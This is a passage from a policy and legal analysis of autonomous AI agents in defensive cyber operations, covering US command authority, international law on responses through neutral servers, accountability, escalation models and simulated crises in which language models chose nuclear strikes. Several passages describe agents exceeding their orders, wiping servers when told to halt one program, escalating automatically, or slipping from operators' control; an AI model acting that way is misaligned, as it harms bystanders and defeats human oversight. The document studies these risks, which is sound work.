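Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), researchers at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, observe in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that rules of engagement assume a human decision-maker. They also think that agents might avoid some of the errors people make under stress. In 1988, for example, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner with 290 people on board over the Persian Gulf because they judged it to be an Iranian fighter about to attack. Crew members had reported the aircraft descending towards them while the ship's computers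 correctly showed it climbing. Software that simply acted on the altitude data would not have made that mistake, though it might have made others.

### Inside and outside the defended network

US military doctrine for cyberspace divides defensive actions the same way as the columns of the earlier grid. The public 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-12 distinguishes internal defensive measures, which stay within the defended network, from response actions, which take effect outside it without the permission of the affected system's owner. Standing orders cover the internal measures, such as hunting for intruders and rebuilding compromised servers. Response actions need a properly coordinated military order, with careful attention to their scope and the rules of engagement, even when their purpose is purely defensive, and some may amount to a use of force.

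The type of order an agent needs depends on whether it has the system owner's permission, not on whether the action is reversible. Under a standing order, an agent could in principle wipe its own command's servers, but it would need a specific order to pause one program for ten minutes on someone else's machine without permission.

The doctrine also classes areas of cyberspace as blue if the United States and its partners protect them, red if an adversary owns or controls them, and grey otherwise. An adversary controls a machine only if it can direct the machine to the exclusion of others. A hijacked server that still works for its hospital is therefore grey, even while attackers are sending traffic through it. An agent ordered to act only in red areas would have to leave that server alone, which it could do reliably only if it could tell grey areas from red ones.

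This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the standing rules, under which a commander always keeps the right of unit self-defence. If someone were about to disable a warship's engines through a server abroad, that right might allow the commander to switch off the server without waiting for an order. The published texts do not settle this, and the part of the standing rules on information operations is classified.

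### From Presidential Policy Directive 20 to delegated authority

Since 2012, the power to approve response actions has moved from the president towards the Pentagon. Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 that October, and the *Guardian* published it in June 2013 after Edward Snowden leaked it. The directive required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, serious retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. Officials were also supposed to get the consent of countries where the effects would occur, unless they were acting in self-defence or the president had approved the operation without it.

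If there was no time to reach the president, the directive let the defence secretary order a defensive operation abroad to prevent imminent loss of life or damage of lasting national importance. The secretary first had to determine that ordinary network defence and law enforcement would not work in time, that the action was reasonably likely not to have significant consequences, and that its intended effects were non-lethal. The action could go no further than the threat required, and the president had to hear about it as soon as feasible.

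Under the 2012 rules, a member of the cabinet had to make the decision even in an emergency. The burden of proof also differed from that in the August 2026 memorandum on private companies. The 2012 emergency test required the official to find that serious consequences were unlikely, while the memorandum rules out operations likely to cause death or serious injury. If nobody knows what a foreign server does, an official cannot honestly make either finding, so disabling the server would fail the 2012 test but pass the 2026 one.

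In August 2018 Donald Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in March 2020 that it allows the president to delegate well-defined authority to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Congress also passed a law in August 2018 supporting proportional action against active and systematic cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Press reports in 2022 described a revision under Joe Biden that kept most of the delegation.

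| Decision | Who can take it, on the public record |
|---|---|
| Defend a unit against a hostile act or hostile intent | The unit's commander |
| Defend foreign forces or property | The president or the defence secretary |
| Take defensive measures inside a military network | Commanders, under standing orders |
| Act on a foreign system without its owner's permission | Commanders with a specific order, under authority from the president or, where delegated, the defence secretary |

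Delegation makes fast action by an agent more plausible, because a secretary with standing authority could approve a class of responses before any attack. It is not publicly known whether any secretary has let software decide when to use such an approval.

### The cyberspace gap in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must stop or get further input from its operator.

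None of this covers an agent that acts in cyberspace. The directive's opening pages exclude "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", without giving a reason.

The rule about time and area would suit a defensive agent well, since it would stop an agent permitted to disable one server from following the attackers to the next. Other provisions would fit badly. For example, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, or to the countermeasures it is likely to face, can require a new senior review, but an agent's underlying model may change several times a year, and attackers change their methods more often.

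The directive also waives senior review for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against missiles and other objects that arrive too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle. Supporters of automatic cyber defence could reasonably cite this as a precedent. But an automatic cyber response could disrupt a health service in another country, which a gun firing at missiles near its own ship is unlikely to do.

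The Pentagon may revise Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over force.

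The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 exclusion seems to stand.

CSIS proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any military software agent that selects and engages targets by itself and whose actions can lead to death or destruction. Read literally, that definition includes an agent that erases a foreign server. But the proposal is mainly about software that commands drones, and it does not address the exclusion for cyberspace, which the Pentagon would also have to remove to cover such an agent.

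Dotterrer and colleagues find that the 2025 executive orders encouraged the use of AI in cyber defence without creating any new policy or authority for using it in cyber operations. Commanders must still follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the order for the operation. Under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, people remain responsible for AI systems and must be able to deactivate one that misbehaves. According to CSIS, NSPM-11 places accountability at every level of command and requires that people be able to monitor and correct a system. These requirements are sensible, but they do not specify how sure an agent must be before it acts or which actions it must leave to a person.

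### Self-defence, countermeasures and necessity

A valid order makes an operation lawful under American rules, but the operation may still break international law, and governments disagree about where a breach begins. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, argued in 2018 that no specific rule protects sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. On that view, a brief, harmless interruption of a foreign server may need no justification. France and many other countries think such an intrusion can violate sovereignty by itself, in which case the state carrying it out needs the other country's consent or a legal ground for acting without it.

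Self-defence is the most permissive legal ground for a response and the hardest to qualify for. The UN Charter allows it in response to an armed attack, which in cyberspace means an operation with effects comparable to those of bombs or missiles. Most ransomware falls well below that threshold. The response may cause permanent destruction, but it must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council. Governments disagree about whether a group with no state behind it can commit an armed attack.

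Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state takes in response to less serious wrongs, to persuade the responsible state to stop. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) sets out the usual conditions. Countermeasures must stay below the level of force, be commensurate with the injury, and be temporary and, where possible, reversible. The injured state normally gives notice first, but may skip this in urgent cases. It may take countermeasures only against a state, so it has to attribute the wrong to one.

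Hungary abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it shared with Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. In 1997, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate, depriving Hungary of its fair share of the water. The court therefore did not need to rule on whether the diversion was reversible.

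Unlike the other grounds, necessity does not require anyone to have done wrong, so the state need not identify an attacker. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. Hungary pleaded necessity in the same case, citing environmental danger, and lost because the danger was neither certain nor imminent enough.

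| | Must it identify a responsible state? | Must it warn first? | Must the effects be reversible? | What if it made an honest mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Usually; disputed for non-state groups | No, but it must report afterwards | No | Disputed |
| Countermeasures | Yes | Normally, except in urgent cases | Where possible | It is responsible for the harm |
| Necessity | No | No fixed rule | Not as such | The plea fails if the peril was not real |

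The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the standard text on state responsibility, says that a state taking countermeasures based on its own assessment of the facts does so at its own risk. If it blames the wrong government, its good faith doesn't make the countermeasure lawful. If an AI agent acts when it is 95% sure who is responsible, its government is still liable in the 5% of cases where the agent is wrong, even if acting was reasonable given the odds.

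The law on mistaken self-defence is less clear. Many lawyers would excuse a mistake that was reasonable on the information available. But in *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for a missile that hit a tanker, and refused to accept the US attacks on Iranian platforms as self-defence. The court also held that the test of necessity is objective and leaves states no discretion.

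### A relay in a neutral country

Ireland is militarily neutral, so the HSE's two hijacked servers are a good test case. Suppose attackers are using one of them to send commands to malware inside a US military hospital, and the malware has started encrypting the hospital's files. The hospital's agent can block the server's address, stop the relay program running on it, or erase the server.

Blocking is an internal measure and raises no difficulty. Halting the program and erasing the server both change an Irish computer without its owner's permission.

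If the attackers are ordinary criminals, the United States cannot take countermeasures because no state has broken an obligation. It could try to argue that Ireland broke one by letting its territory be used for the attack, but governments dispute how far such a duty goes. The duty would also normally apply only if Ireland knew about the attack, and the HSE's own staff misunderstood what their servers were doing.

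If the attackers are Russian officers, the United States may take countermeasures against Russia. But the relay server is Irish, and Russia's wrongdoing does not excuse the United States from its obligations to Ireland. Attributing the attack to Russia, which might take months, would therefore not make it lawful to damage the server.

The United States could claim self-defence only if the attack were grave enough to kill patients or do comparable harm. Even then, it would have to show why it needed to act in Ireland. Some governments accept action on an uninvolved state's territory, but generally only if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the attack. The agent could not determine whether Ireland met that condition unless someone had asked the Irish government.

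Necessity comes closest to fitting because it can be invoked without attributing the attack. It fails if blocking the address would have been enough. If the malware also took commands from elsewhere and threatened life support, halting the relay program might qualify, as long as nothing else on the server stopped. Erasing a server full of patient records would almost certainly not qualify, because it would impair an essential Irish interest.

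Consent avoids most of these problems, and a government can give it before an attack. Ireland, for example, might agree to let partner agencies halt a known relay program on public servers if they notify Irish authorities at once and change nothing else. An agent could check these conditions far more easily than it could judge whether a peril is grave and imminent. Such agreements would not cover the many relays in countries that refuse to sign them.

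Host countries care about being asked before a foreign military acts on servers in their territory. In 2016, US Cyber Command deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries, some of them allies. American officials had argued fiercely beforehand over whether to tell those governments, according to the *Washington Post*.

If the United States and Russia were at war, the law of neutrality would also apply. The Hague Convention of 1907 makes neutral territory inviolable but does not require a neutral state to stop either side from using its telephone and telegraph lines. If the same applies to internet traffic, as many lawyers think, messages passing through an Irish server would not by themselves put Ireland in breach or expose the server to attack.

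If the agent halts the wrong program and an Irish laboratory loses a day's work, the United States owes Ireland reparation unless it has a valid legal ground, however carefully its officers tested the agent. This holds even if the agent ignored its instructions. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their orders, and software that those forces operate can hardly give the state a better excuse than a disobedient soldier would.

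### Margulies's case for autonomous cyber action

Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, thinks the law should leave room for agents that respond without specific human approval. If a state launches an all-out attack on another's power grid, the victim may have no time to investigate whether its firewalls have held or whether a milder response would do. A rule requiring this assessment after the attack began could leave the victim unable to respond. Margulies would let the victim do most of the assessment in advance, by testing its passive defences and milder options and then setting an agent to recognise the kind of attack that would defeat them.

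If officials find malicious emails aimed at a power plant's engineers, they have time to search the network and warn staff, so immediate force would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

Margulies would also give the victim a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference in judging how large its response may be. The precedent is a 1978 arbitration about air travel. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights between Paris and Los Angeles. The threatened response would have affected far more flights than the original dispute, but the tribunal did not find it clearly disproportionate and held that such judgements can only be approximate.

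The case for the margin is partly arithmetical. Suppose an attack did 100 units of harm, and the victim's response might do up to 30% more harm than planned. To be certain of staying within 100, the victim would have to plan for about 77. Each exchange would leave the attacker ahead, which would reward whoever struck first. With a margin of 30 units, the victim could plan for the full 100. Margulies still sets limits, so a state that suffers damage to one defence plant might disable several of the attacker's plants, but not the attacker's entire power grid.

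To earn this deference, a state would have to take feasible precautions. It would map its adversaries' networks beforehand, by espionage if necessary. It would cross-check several independent methods, so that an attacker who fooled one would probably not fool the rest. After a response, it would help repair collateral damage, for instance by supplying a software patch, and independent reviewers would examine the agent's performance. Margulies acknowledges that much of this is a proposal for what the law should become, and that the duty to repair is the least practicable part and the furthest from existing law.

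In the proposal, Margulies warns that small changes to an input can produce large errors, and that an agent trained mostly on analyses of one country, such as Iran, may blame that country for attacks by others. Cross-checking would miss such errors whenever the methods being compared fail on the same cases.

The espionage requirement is more troubling. In Margulies's main example, a state hides an agent inside another government's networks. When the agent detects an attack starting there, it strikes back at once, and the state avoids wrongly blaming a third country. But the agent can observe only which machines an attack comes from. When Turla used the Iranian hackers' servers, the attack would have looked Iranian to an agent watching those servers. A government that finds foreign software in its networks, set to attack when triggered, could also reasonably treat it as evidence of hostile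 intent. If every state hid such agents, each would have grounds to accuse the others of preparing an attack.

The legal basis for the margin is also uneven. The 1978 arbitration supports some flexibility for countermeasures, but a margin for self-defence is hard to reconcile with the ICJ's refusal to allow any discretion about necessity. The arbitration also involved only the two governments in dispute, whereas Margulies would extend the margin to modest collateral damage in neutral states, while also arguing that spillover from self-defence into a third state's networks would be an unlawful use of force. Ireland would have good reason to object to that extension, because the HSE did nothing to forfeit its protection, whatever latitude a victim deserves against its attacker.

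Whether an operation qualifies as a countermeasure can depend on attribution. During the US elections of November 2018, American forces cut off the internet access of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had spread disinformation to voters. Margulies treats the agency as part of the Russian government and approves of the operation as a proportionate countermeasure. US prosecutors, however, had described the agency as an organisation funded by companies belonging to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. If it was acting on its own behalf, the operation could not be justified as a countermeasure, although cutting its connection for a few days might not have needed that justification.

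### Who answers for the agent

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of an accountability gap. Wilson and Donnelly extend this warning to cyber operations in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which software lacks. Its developers are far from the battlefield and cannot foresee everything it will do, and a commander can claim that the system was a black box whose output seemed trustworthy. If an agent shut off a hospital's power by mistake, they argue, assigning responsibility would be impossible.

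A state can be responsible for harm caused by its AI agent even if nobody intended it. If an agent operated by the United States damaged an Irish laboratory, for example, Ireland would not have to prove that any American meant to do so. Individuals are harder to hold criminally responsible. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but it does not cover an AI agent's actions because an agent cannot commit a crime. A commander could be directly guilty of launching an attack knowing that it would hit civilians, but an honest misjudgement is rarely a war crime, and war crimes can only be committed in an armed conflict.

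Military discipline reaches further, because an American officer can be court-martialed for dereliction of duty through simple negligence. Pleading that the agent was a black box would therefore fail if a competent commander would have asked for test results first. An officer who had read that a similar agent took a wrong containment step in nearly half of its test incidents could hardly claim to be surprised when this agent took one too.

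The plea is stronger for a duty officer who inherits an agent that others chose, tested and configured. It would be unfair to blame that officer for a target the agent selected in two seconds. It would make more sense to hold responsible whoever decided which actions the agent could take alone, and Margulies's independent reviews could help establish whether that decision was careless. Even if nobody can read the model's reasoning directly, reviewers can rerun an incident with one input changed at a time to find what caused the error. Margulies wants the reviewers to come from outside the chain of command, with help from civilian engineers, because the officers who approved an agent have an interest in calling its mistake unforeseeable.

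Hiring a contractor would not remove the state's responsibility either. Companies in the August 2026 programme act for the government, so the United States would probably be responsible to Ireland for a server that a company's agent wrecked, regardless of who pays under the contract.

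## How a defensive action can escalate a conflict

Reparation can settle a mistake only if the injured government waits for it. If an American AI agent wrecked an Irish hospital server, Ireland would probably respond through diplomats, but a government that believed it was under attack might retaliate before anyone explained the mistake. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict as each side responds to the other, and a defensive action can start it in several ways.

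### Four routes to escalation

A defensive action can escalate a conflict by hitting the wrong party, either because the attacker used a false flag or because the defender made an ordinary mistake. If a bank's agent disables a server at a power company abroad, it looks to the power company like an unprovoked attack. The law firm Steptoe, in an analysis of the August 2026 programme for American companies, warns that a business whose machines were hijacked to carry out an attack could lose them again in the operation against the attackers.

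A defensive action can escalate a conflict even when it hits the right party, because that party may misread it. Suppose an agent enters a foreign military server to stop one relay program. The officers who find it see unknown software in full control of a machine that also carries orders to air-defence units. They cannot know that the agent will stop one program and leave.

**Acting on a third state's territory.** An ally whose territory hosts the server is unlikely to retaliate, but it can refuse the next request for help, which operations such as the PlugX clean-up depend on. Steptoe thinks some hostile governments may treat the American programme itself as an escalation and support more attacks on US companies, including companies that never joined it.

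Two automated defences can escalate a conflict if each classifies the other's response as a new attack. This could have happened between Hospital A and the HSE in May 2021. The exchange can go through many rounds before anyone reads a log, even if nobody on either side wants a conflict.

### When each side answers the other automatically

Suppose each side responds with $r$ times the harm it thinks it has received, and overestimates that harm by a fraction $e$. If $x_n$ is the harm that the $n$th response really does, then

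$$x_{n+1} = r(1+e)\,x_n$$

If $r = 0.9$ and both sides perceive the harm accurately, each response is 10% smaller than the one before, and the exchange fades. If both sides overestimate the harm by 20%, each response is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the size of the one before, and the responses roughly double in size over ten rounds. The table starts from an attack that does 100 units of harm.

| Overestimate | Factor | 5th response | 10th response | 20th response |
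|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| 20% | 1.08 | 147 | 216 | 466 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 219 | 481 | 2,311 |

Neither side would think of itself as the aggressor. Suppose side A does 100 units of harm. Side B perceives 120 and does 108 in return, which it regards as restraint because it is less than the harm it perceived. A then perceives almost 130 and concludes that B's response was almost 30% larger than A's own action.

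Overestimates of this size are plausible. An attacker counts the servers it disabled, while a victim also counts everything that failed because it relied on those servers. A hospital that unplugs every desktop as a precaution may blame the whole outage on the attacker.

In 2011, the pricing software of two Amazon booksellers got into such a loop. Seller A's software kept its price at 0.998 times seller B's, while B's set its price at 1.27 times A's. Each cycle therefore raised both prices by more than a quarter, even though A always slightly undercut B. The price of a textbook on flies reached $23.7 million before someone intervened.

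An exchange grows when the product of the two sides' factors is above 1, so one side can stop the growth by being cautious enough. Against an opponent with a factor of 1.08, a defender needs a factor below about 0.93. If the defender also overestimates by 20%, it has to aim for an $r$ below 0.77.

The formula does not include the time between responses. If officials take a week over each response, ten responses take ten weeks. Two agents that each respond in 30 seconds would make 120 responses in an hour, and with a growth factor of 1.08 per response, the last would be about 10,000 times the size of the original attack. No real exchange would get that far, but people would have very little time to notice the early rounds.

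One way defenders can limit escalation is to cap the harm each response does. The cap stops the harm from growing, but both sides can keep retaliating. If the defender never does more than 150 units of harm per response, the opponent's responses level off at 162 units, even if the opponent has no cap.

A pause slows the exchange. If the defender waits ten minutes before each response and the opponent still takes 30 seconds, the two sides respond about 11 times in an hour instead of 120, and the harm per response only a little more than doubles. The pause helps more if somebody uses it to check the damage. Once the defender stops overestimating the damage, its factor falls to 0.9. Each pair of responses then multiplies the harm by 0.97, so the exchange slowly fades even though the opponent still overestimates.

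A limit on successive responses ends the exchange whatever the factor is, provided the opponent is only responding to the agent. If an agent may strike back three times before it needs a person's approval, then at a factor of 1.08 the defender takes a last attack of about 159 units and the exchange stops. However, an attacker who learns the limit can use up the three responses with minor attacks and save the serious one for afterwards. The limit should therefore cover only actions outside the defender's network, so that the agent can keep blocking and isolating. Those steps do the other side little harm, so their $r$ is close to zero.

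The model treats harm as a single number, so it cannot represent an action that does little damage but is still seen as a serious escalation, such as briefly interrupting a system that warns of missile attacks. It also holds $r$ constant, although a side that sees its losses mounting may back down or panic. It includes no bystanders, and it assumes that each side can always produce a response of the size it wants, which is often untrue of cyber operations.

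### Blue Security

In 2006 Blue Security, an Israeli start-up, tried something close to $r = 1$ with Blue Frog, an anti-spam service for roughly half a million users. For each spam message a user received, the software sent one removal request to the website the message advertised. A spammer who had written to every user could draw hundreds of thousands of requests, enough to overwhelm a website, even though one request per message sounds proportionate.

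Blue Security claimed that several of the largest spammers had given in. In May 2006, a spammer using the name PharmaMaster retaliated by threatening Blue Frog's users and flooding the company's website with traffic. Blue Security redirected visitors to its blog, hosted by another company, Six Apart. The flood then hit Six Apart and cut off blogs on its TypePad and LiveJournal services for hours. Further attacks disrupted internet companies that Blue Security relied on, along with their other customers.

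Blue Security closed the service about two weeks after the attacks began. Its chief executive said the company had no authority to start a cyber war. The company had kept to its rule of one complaint per message, but the spammer had a botnet and no reason to be proportionate. A defensive step that Blue Security took with its own web address spread much of the harm to people who had probably never heard of Blue Frog.

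### Why cyber operations have seldom escalated

States have mostly escalated less than PharmaMaster did. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that responses to cyber attacks have mostly been restrained and stayed within cyberspace, apart from some arrests and sanctions. In 2017, Russia aimed the destructive malware NotPetya at Ukraine. It spread around the world and did billions of dollars of damage, but no state treated it as grounds for war.

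Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans to test whether they care more about the weapon used in an attack or the damage it causes. According to slides from the research consultancy NSI (2018), the survey used nine scenarios in which a US power plant suffered a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack, with damage ranging from economic effects to loss of life. In 2019, Kreps and Schneider reported that people were considerably less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after other attacks with the same effects.

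Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano found similar restraint in crisis simulations. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes players representing Beijing who preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments rather than launch offensive cyber operations. In a matching survey of 800 people recruited online, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose more escalatory options. The Institute for Defense Analyses summarises a 2019 brief claiming more broadly that cyber operations tend to give great powers a way out of a crisis without military force.

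Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan explained in 2019 why cyber operations might be poor tools for escalation. Getting into a valuable system takes preparation, so a government may have nothing ready when it wants to retaliate. The effects are uncertain and often limited. An attack may also reveal the government's access to a system, so the government could lose a source of intelligence. Because cyber attacks rarely do damage on the scale of bombs, they rarely justify a military reply. Their later book, *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, adds that secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down, but makes an exception for threats to the systems that control nuclear weapons.

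All this evidence comes from people who had time to decide. Survey respondents could think before answering, and governments often take months. Some reasons for restraint would survive automation, because people would still decide whether to send aircraft. Others would weaken. For example, an agent that can break into a server on its own within an hour needs less preparation, and secrecy does not give people time to calm down if software has already responded. An agent will also protect an intelligence source only if somebody has told it the source exists.

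*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes two ways in which AI could cause a cyber conflict to escalate accidentally beyond cyberspace. More attacks mean more chances that one of them crosses the threshold for escalation, and governments may hand decisions to less qualified agents because the agents are faster. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which used a wargame with 580 players to study cyber threats to nuclear forces, gives some support for the second danger. Fear for their own command systems encouraged players to delegate or automate the decision to launch, although it did not make them rush to strike first. A cyber threat can therefore lead people to give up the slow decisions that have kept cyber conflicts small.

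### What language models do in simulated crises

The best-known early test of AI in this role is a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. In each run, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one language model played eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiations to nuclear attack. The five models tested are now long out of date, but all of them escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that arms races emerged even from a neutral start. The worst escalation came from a version of GPT-4 without the training on human feedback that makes models more restrained.

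Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario with a small open model, Mistral 7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Results from one small model are limited evidence for that conclusion, especially since the study did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, and a nation that never responded to anything would also get a low score.

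In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both the models and the human participants chose more severe actions in the second round of geopolitical simulations than in the first. Some of the escalation therefore comes from the scenario, regardless of whether people or models are playing.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then, without seeing the other's choice, chose an action that could differ from what they had announced. The paper reports tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of games and nuclear threats in 95%, though King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded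 something, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

The game's rules explain part of this. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a big enough lead won the game. A concession therefore usually meant losing territory. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so one side could launch alone and win. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

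Deadlines also seemed to affect escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and lost all of those games. In games with a deadline, it used the weapons every time and won 75%. But the deadline games also had different and often more frightening scenarios, so, as Payne acknowledges, the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

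Under Payne's accident rule, a nuclear-level choice had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the choice learned that this was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks happened this way, after it had chosen a less severe action. A government would be in the same position if its defensive agent wiped a server when the operator wanted only one program stopped. The other side would see the wiped server without knowing that it was a mistake.

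Models choose nuclear options much less often when they answer single questions than when they play Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers. Repetition could account for much of the difference from Payne's results. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 15% chance of a nuclear choice each turn would make at least one in about 93% of games of that length. Similarly, even a small chance of escalating on each alert adds up for an agent that handles thousands of them.

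The wording of the question also changes the answer. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike led three of the eight models to choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. When only the order of the options changed, all five runs gave the same answer on just 43% of the escalation prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a single decision in a board game where launching was always the winning move, varying only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

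None of these models was defending a network, and Payne told Axios that no one is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, though models already advise human strategists. The studies are a poor guide to how often a defensive agent would escalate. They are better evidence that an agent's instructions and measure of success affect whether it escalates. An agent that earns credit for every hostile server it disables, and none for leaving alone a server it is unsure about, has incentives much like those in Payne's game.

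### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, by a colleague of the report's writers, quotes the report's definition of these agents as systems that can run cyber operations by themselves at the level of sophisticated criminal groups "and possibly even intelligence agencies". They would work for weeks or months against well-defended networks. The institute gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for their arrival if the trends it used continued, but progress since then suggests they may arrive sooner.

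The institute worries that such agents could escalate a conflict by accident, but it doesn't expect them to make governments more willing to start a war on purpose. Cheaper operations against military systems mean more chances to hit the wrong one, and operators know less about how an AI agent can fail than about how ordinary malware can. The report compares three kinds of target.

| Target | The institute's view of the escalation risk |
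|---|---|
| Civilian systems, such as banks and hospitals | Governments would probably have time to calm things down |
| Physical infrastructure, such as ports and power grids | A state that sets out to do this is probably already prepared for war |
| Military systems connected to nuclear forces | The victim may fear a first strike and have no time to check |

The danger in the last row comes from systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An operation against ordinary military communications might also disable a country's missile warning. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so officials would have less time than that to judge the intruder's purpose. Senior US commanders have called the present cyber threat to their nuclear command systems fairly minimal, largely because the equipment is old and poorly connected, but modernisation will connect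 more of it.

The report is mostly about offensive agents, and its reassurance about infrastructure doesn't apply to defensive ones. A state that deliberately attacks a power grid may well be ready for war. But a defensive agent could follow an intruder back through a relay and shut down a machine that happens to run part of the grid, even though its state has made no preparations for war. The victim would see the same damage in both cases.

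### Forbidden targets and hotlines

The institute wants states to promise not to use autonomous agents against critical infrastructure or civilian targets, including hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems. The promise would extend voluntary norms that UN members endorsed in 2015, under which states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or harm the teams that respond to cyber emergencies. In June 2021 Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors the United States considered off limits. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those commitments would not stop an agent from disabling a warning system by accident.

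A list of forbidden targets helps only if the agent can recognise them. From outside, a hijacked hospital server may look like any other relay. Attackers who read the list would also learn where to hide, since an agent that obeyed it would never attack a relay inside a hospital. The defender could still block the relay's address, so sparing the relay would usually do the defender little harm.

It would be safer to reverse the rule and let an agent act only on machines that somebody has already identified. Just Security's proposal for the American programme would partly do this by restricting AI operations to groups against which the benefit of acting clearly outweighs the risks, including the risk that operators lose control of the agent. A narrower list of targets would also keep agents away from cases where a disaster is unlikely but possible, which the ban on "Critical Outcomes" does not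 rule out.

Hotlines are meant to clear up misunderstandings after an action. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to add a direct line for cyber incidents to their Cold War crisis links. In November 2024, after relations had broken down over Ukraine, the Kremlin said the hotline for defusing crises was not in use. That year the UN also opened a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents, so a government can at least find the right office to call.

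A call to the other side can correct the kind of mistake described in Payne's accident rule, where only one side knows that an action went too far. The caller has to offer more than an apology, because a deliberate attacker would apologise too. The agent's log, the order that limited the agent, and an offer to help with repairs would each make the explanation easier to believe.

The call also takes time. If two agents are exchanging a response every 30 seconds, and each response does 1.08 times the harm of the one before, a ten-minute call would allow 20 more responses. The last would do nearly five times the harm of the one that prompted the call. To prevent this, the agents would have to stop before the call began.

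## Human approval when attacks move faster than people

Two agents will stop for a phone call only if someone with the authority to halt them is watching. Similarly, if an organisation makes its own agent ask before acting, the attack may be over before anyone reads the request.

### How fast intrusions move

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised computer to another. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells fast defences, so it has a commercial interest in reporting short times.

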